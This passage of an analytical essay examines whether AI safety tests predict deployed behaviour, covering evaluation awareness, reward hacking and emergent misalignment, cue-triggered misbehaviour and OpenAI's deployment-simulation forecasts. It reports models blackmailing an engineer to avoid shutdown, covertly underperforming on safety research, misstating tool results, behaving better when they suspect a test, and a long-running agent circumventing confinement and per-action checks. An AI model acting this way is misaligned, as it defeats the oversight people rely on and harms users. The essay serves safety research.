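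This estimate has two gaps. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the true $a$ could be much higher than the voiced share. Training may also have changed how the model responds when it recognises a test, lowering $c_A$ to almost nothing and $c_U$ by much less. The fall on the production-like chats is some evidence that $c_U$ fell too, assuming the model took those chats for real conversations.

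The problem grew quickly in newer models. Hobbhahn reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before his October 2025 talk, voiced awareness of being tested in 54% of cases on the strictest measure. He said he no longer knew what to make of its test results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) concludes that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

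Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and reported that its pre-release tests had not anticipated behaviour this severe. In simulated replications, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to real systems. A model may deceive less when it suspects a test but attack more freely when it suspects a simulation, so a test score could overstate or understate its safety.

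### Chat training scored on chats and on agentic tasks

The second experiment concerns *reward hacking*, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to do this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models learned about the possible hacks either from the prompt or, before the reinforcement learning, from synthetic articles and blog posts. Once they had learned to use the hacks, the models also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding scores, a pattern called *emergent misalignment*.

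Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, which included realistic sessions with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Because 70% is the highest figure, other agentic tests presumably showed larger improvements. On the worst test, a hypothetical model that had misbehaved in 20% of cases before the training would still do so in about 14%.

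A developer who tested only in the chat format would have concluded that safety training had removed the problem. The result shows that a gain in chats does not always carry over to agentic work.

The result is much weaker evidence about natural shifts. Researchers wrote the chat and agentic tests and chose situations in which misbehaviour was possible. The agentic tests resemble the way people use such models more closely than a list of questions does, but the result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in actual coding sessions, or whether the share of misbehaviour remaining after training would be nearer 70% or zero there. Chats and agentic tasks also differ in several ways at once, including length, tools, and what the model can gain, so even a perfect replication would not show which difference kept the training from carrying over. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same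 objection to natural image tests.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the first part with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. They easily produced reward hacking, but broad misalignment was harder to produce and varied between models, runs and tests. In their most striking run with synthetic documents, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. A second run of the same model gave 39% and 3.5%. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from the documents. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents made two of their four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning.

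Their main experiments stop before the safety training, so they give no evidence for or against the gap between chats and agentic tasks. But they show that an average over tests can hide much of a model's harmful behavior, since a short list of general questions would have made that Olmo model look nearly harmless.

### Training on the test scenario, or on something else

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest why chat training can leave such a gap. Nearly all of the safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier models because people mostly used them for chatting. In fictional agentic scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think that the safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had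 learned from general text about how an AI in a story behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

They then tested ways to close the gap, in effect comparing training on material like the test with training on material unlike it. The table's scores are averages over three agentic tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Training sizes are in tokens, the word fragments a language model processes.

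| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

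The second row is surprising because the training helped little, even though every example showed the AI refusing almost exactly the temptation it would meet in the tests. It helped more once the answers also gave reasons for refusing. The last row matters more for transfer. In those chats, the user faces the dilemma, the model uses no tools, and the AI has nothing to gain or lose. Training on them worked as well as training on scenarios copied from the tests, with about 1/28 as much data.

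On a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct, which neither method had targeted, the advice chats reduced misalignment but training on test-like scenarios did not. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it improves the score that developers would use to detect the problem without improving much else. They also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer methods instead.

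Mintun and colleagues found that image augmentations help most against corruptions that change a network's activations in a similar way. The advice chats may be only an apparent counterexample. A chat about whether to break a rule and an agent's own decision to break it could produce similar activations even though the texts look different, but Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this. They did measure the effect of the answers' quality. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written description of its intended character, the advice chats left the model misaligned in 19% of cases, hardly better than no extra training, so the chats' unfamiliarity alone does not explain their benefit.

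Other changes that had little to do with the tests also helped. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, though the model never needed the tools, sped up improvement on the agentic tests somewhat. In a separate experiment, training on many documents about Claude's intended character, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The broader assessment was also Anthropic's own, and researchers or models wrote all the test scenarios, so the study shows transfer between constructed shifts. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

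### Misbehaviour that remains in particular contexts

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security flaws that the user had not asked for, and applied remedies that other researchers had proposed. They then asked the models the same eight open questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad data. For the insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string.

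| Model and training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requests for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The treated models looked aligned on plain questions without the cue, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the cue, the misbehaviour returned and was as broad as in untreated models, including harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

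The third row is much weaker evidence than the first two. Its 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, from three fine-tuning runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions. Later training on helpful chats had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, with or without the cue. The effect also depends on the model. With the teaching data in the fourth row, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the cue.

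In the image experiments, models made most of their errors on photos far from the training data. Here, models misbehave mostly on inputs that resemble the bad part of their training data. Testing further from the training data, as the anti-scheming study did to make its evaluations demanding, would make this failure harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues note that a developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cue. Users may well supply it, though, since they often ask for Python code.

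They also examined *inoculation prompting*, a remedy that Anthropic has started to use in training its production models. The training prompt describes the unwanted behaviour as acceptable in this setting, so that the model does not take it as a sign of its general character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. In the smaller experiments, inoculated models behaved well without the prompt but often misbehaved when given it again, and sometimes when given a prompt with similar wording but the opposite meaning.

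The two sets of results need not conflict. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured misalignment without the training prompt, and the smaller experiments also showed improvement in that condition. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning during training, and each feature reduced misalignment when Dubiński and colleagues tested it separately. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, lowered misalignment under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data lowered it from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised fine-tuning and leave tests with full reinforcement learning to future work.

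## Forecasting misbehaviour in deployed language models

Most of the language-model tests described so far use situations that researchers either wrote themselves or chose because a model had already failed in them, as with the production-like chat test of anti-scheming training. Such tests can't show how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method for estimating that rate before a model is released. The team took real conversations between people and an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After the release, they counted again in real traffic.

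### How deployment simulation works

Call the unreleased model $X$ and the model already in use $Y$. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Let $X$ write the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
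4. Fix a list of behaviours and a grading prompt for each, and let another model grade every reply. The share of replies that show behaviour $c$, written $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$. Compare the rate found there, $r_c(X)$, with the forecast.

The conversation openings are unedited, so the inputs are about as natural as they can be. Users may still bring different requests to the new model, or the simulated setting may differ from the real product. The graders are the same before and after release, so some of their mistakes cancel out, but both counts will miss any behaviour the graders can't detect. To detect deception, the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning being honest.

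Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who allow OpenAI to learn from their conversations. They excluded business customers, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 behaviours, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task.

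### Predicting which behaviours become more common

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which the company reports in its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models).

Challenging Prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They are similar to ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photos that one network got wrong. The study therefore compared a representative sample of natural data with a sample selected for failure. It didn't compare handwritten tests on direction or on rates, so it doesn't settle how well synthetic scenarios would have done. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls Challenging Prompts "standard tests", which could give the false impression that the simulation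 beat handwritten tests.

The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so there are 27 changes to predict over three releases. The table groups them by how much the real rate changed.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

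Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but this matters less because developers mostly want to know about large ones.

The simulation predicted large changes better than the hard prompts did, but the comparison rests on few cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases, for which the team already had the outcomes. The simulation was right on all four large changes at the GPT-5.4 release, and the hard prompts were right on two.

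### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation between simulated and real rates is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, invented facts occur about 70 times as often as extremist content. Any forecast that reflects this difference will correlate well with the real rates. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the simulated rates and the old model's rates both correlate with the real rates at about 0.87. In the driving-scene study, general skill at segmentation may have similarly inflated the correlation between performance in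 simulated and real weather.

A harder question is whether the simulation forecasts better than the two simple methods. The table gives the rates of five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures also serves as the forecast that assumes no change.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
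| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in misstated tool results almost exactly, which no forecast based on the old rates could have done. But it also predicted that the rate of invented facts would halve, and that rate rose somewhat instead.

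Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. For a forecast rate $p$ and a real rate $q$, both small, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} - q + p.$$

This penalty grows with a behaviour's real rate. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremist content and 2.5 for invented facts, yet the penalty for invented facts was about 40 times as large. A few common behaviours therefore largely determine which method does best on average.

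The team used a sign-flip test to check whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance. If the methods were equally good, each behaviour's difference in score would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Nine behaviours give 512 combinations of signs, and the $p$-value is the share that favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does.

The team publicly preregistered its forecasts, which is rare in this field. But the history is somewhat messy, and the $p$-values changed a lot.

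| Version of the forecasts | Against "nothing changes" | Against hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| Revised on 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.199 | 0.0059 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The April revision followed improvements to the simulated setting. For the last row, the team corrected two errors, one in the rates estimated from the hard prompts and one in the old rate for invented facts, which it had copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.0469 should not count as confirmatory. The only forecasts the team made entirely before the release did not significantly beat either simple method.

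The simulation scored better than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. By multiplicative error, it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold and on 3 of the other 9. This split is a fair description of the results, but it favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

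A developer could reasonably use both the old rate and the simulated one. If the two are close, the old rate is probably the better estimate. A large predicted change, like the one for misstated tool results, deserves attention but may be an artefact of the simulation.

### Why calculator hacking was underestimated

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit, run on a simulation of that release, would have found it beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

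For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find the source of the error, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. The model and the openings both matched deployment, so any remaining gap must come from the simulated setting. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to those openings with its replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations. The simulated setting accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

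Williams and colleagues generated the replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves real users. They suspect this was the main problem and say they have since fixed it. Their explanation is plausible because calculator hacking is a way of using a tool, so it could easily depend on how the tool is set up. The paper doesn't include a later chat forecast to confirm the fix.

The other problem, that people may use a new model differently, was smaller than the team expected. But these were successive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

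Forecasts also miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Even above that limit, a forecast can depend on a handful of replies. For example, a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 from roughly 200,000 conversations is based on two or three.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

In the anti-scheming study, models sometimes recognised a test and behaved better for it. Replaying real conversations should make this harder. Williams and colleagues checked with three measures, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

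- *Evaluation detection*: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the finished transcript and decides whether it comes from a test or from real use.
- *Voiced awareness*: a monitor looks for reasoning in which the model states that someone is testing its alignment.
- *Metagaming*: a monitor looks for reasoning about how the task is graded or overseen. OpenAI introduced this term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

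| Source of the transcripts | Detected as a test | Voiced awareness | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

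Across all the conventional tests, including two that OpenAI keeps private, the detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. In the few real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

The tests for scheming come from the anti-scheming study, so GPT-5.2 can identify nearly every transcript from that suite as a test when asked. It doesn't necessarily suspect a test unprompted. It voiced that suspicion in about a quarter of cases, nearly all from a single test about sabotage, and never in several of the other tests. The share of cases in which recognition affects behaviour is probably between these two figures, but neither measure can determine it.

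The similarity between real and simulated conversations is the paper's strongest result, but the test was easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own, and the comparison did not cover this case.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI developed the method, ran it on private data, and graded the results with its own model. Outside researchers can't repeat the main test because they don't have the conversations or the real rates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) began assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. This could eventually lead to an independent check.

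A partial alternative is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given behaviour less often, and was right 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

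WildChat predicted ordinary chat failures much better than failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. For six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as invented facts and misstated tool results, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this 37-fold difference, since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that forecasts for these behaviours were worse because WildChat contains little work with tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the conversations they used have no more than two user messages.

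Outsiders also can't read the models' private reasoning. In this larger comparison, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, as one would expect for a behaviour defined by the model's knowledge.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare a synthetic test with natural data. They ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model judged their WildChat replies to be misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

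That is a far closer match than the image studies found between corruptions and ImageNetV2. But the models differ greatly in age and quality, and newer ones tend to do better on both measures, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge could explain the match. Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect common faults, such as agreeing too readily or making things up. If so, the match is weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri was built to find.

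### Forecasting a model and testing a fix

All these studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether a gain on a constructed test transfers to real use, and neither can the driving-scene correlations.

A developer could use deployment simulation to study whether anti-scheming training reduces deception in deployment as much as it does on handwritten tests. They could replay the same conversation openings with two versions of one model, one with the training and one without, and compare the fall in deception with the fall on the handwritten tests. The result would still be a simulated rate, but it would be much closer to real use than any test in the anti-scheming study. Williams and colleagues didn't try this.

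### Agents that use tools

The check against real rates after release covers only chat. Agents are harder to test because they may call hundreds of tools in one session, each call can depend on files or services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. This judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information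 and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This is a good check of the simulated tools, but it isn't a forecast because the model and the sessions were already known. The team published predictions for GPT-5.5's internal use but did not compare them with what happened afterwards. The internal users were also employees of an AI company, who are not typical users.

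OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

### Long-running agents in real use

Some agents now work for hours or days without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using such a model, it sometimes got around technical restrictions meant to confine it, or checks that examined one action at a time. OpenAI says its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures. The company found them because access was limited and monitored, and it then paused access.

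The tests appear to have missed the behaviour because they were built for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but the new one kept trying, sometimes for an hour. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

Replaying single replies would probably not have helped much either. The conversations would have come from older models that people used for shorter tasks, but the failures developed over many steps. Williams and colleagues exclude this kind of sudden change in ability from their claims.

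OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

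OpenAI also reports that improving results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. Among these sources, this is the closest to a claim that a gain on a constructed test transferred to real use, but the evidence is weak. The company gives no figures, and it changed the training, monitoring and user controls at about the same time. The tests also copied failures that had already occurred in the same setting, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

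Pre-release tests do find some problems. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. But in a later case, as with the long-running model, the problem first appeared in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra working less effectively on safety research and then built a test for it, according to the company's account in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

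### Tests that make agents look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to do better when it recognises a test.

Hsu and Arnesen suggest that whether robustness gains on synthetic shifts transfer to natural ones depends on what a model thinks the test is about. In an experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gaps between test and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model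 might, for example, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

This complicates the anti-scheming study's finding that adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning lowered the rate of covert actions. Those remarks were about tests of alignment or honesty, so they described the purpose of the test roughly correctly, and the two results may well be compatible.

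OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, despite the gap, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The evidence is modest, since it covers only six models, but it suggests that such a test can help a developer choose between models even when it gives the wrong failure rate for all of them.

OpenAI now acknowledges that models can also detect when a deployment is simulated. Even when a task comes from real use, inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models are better at spotting them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The nearly equal detection rates for real and simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, so developers would have to measure them again for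 each new model.
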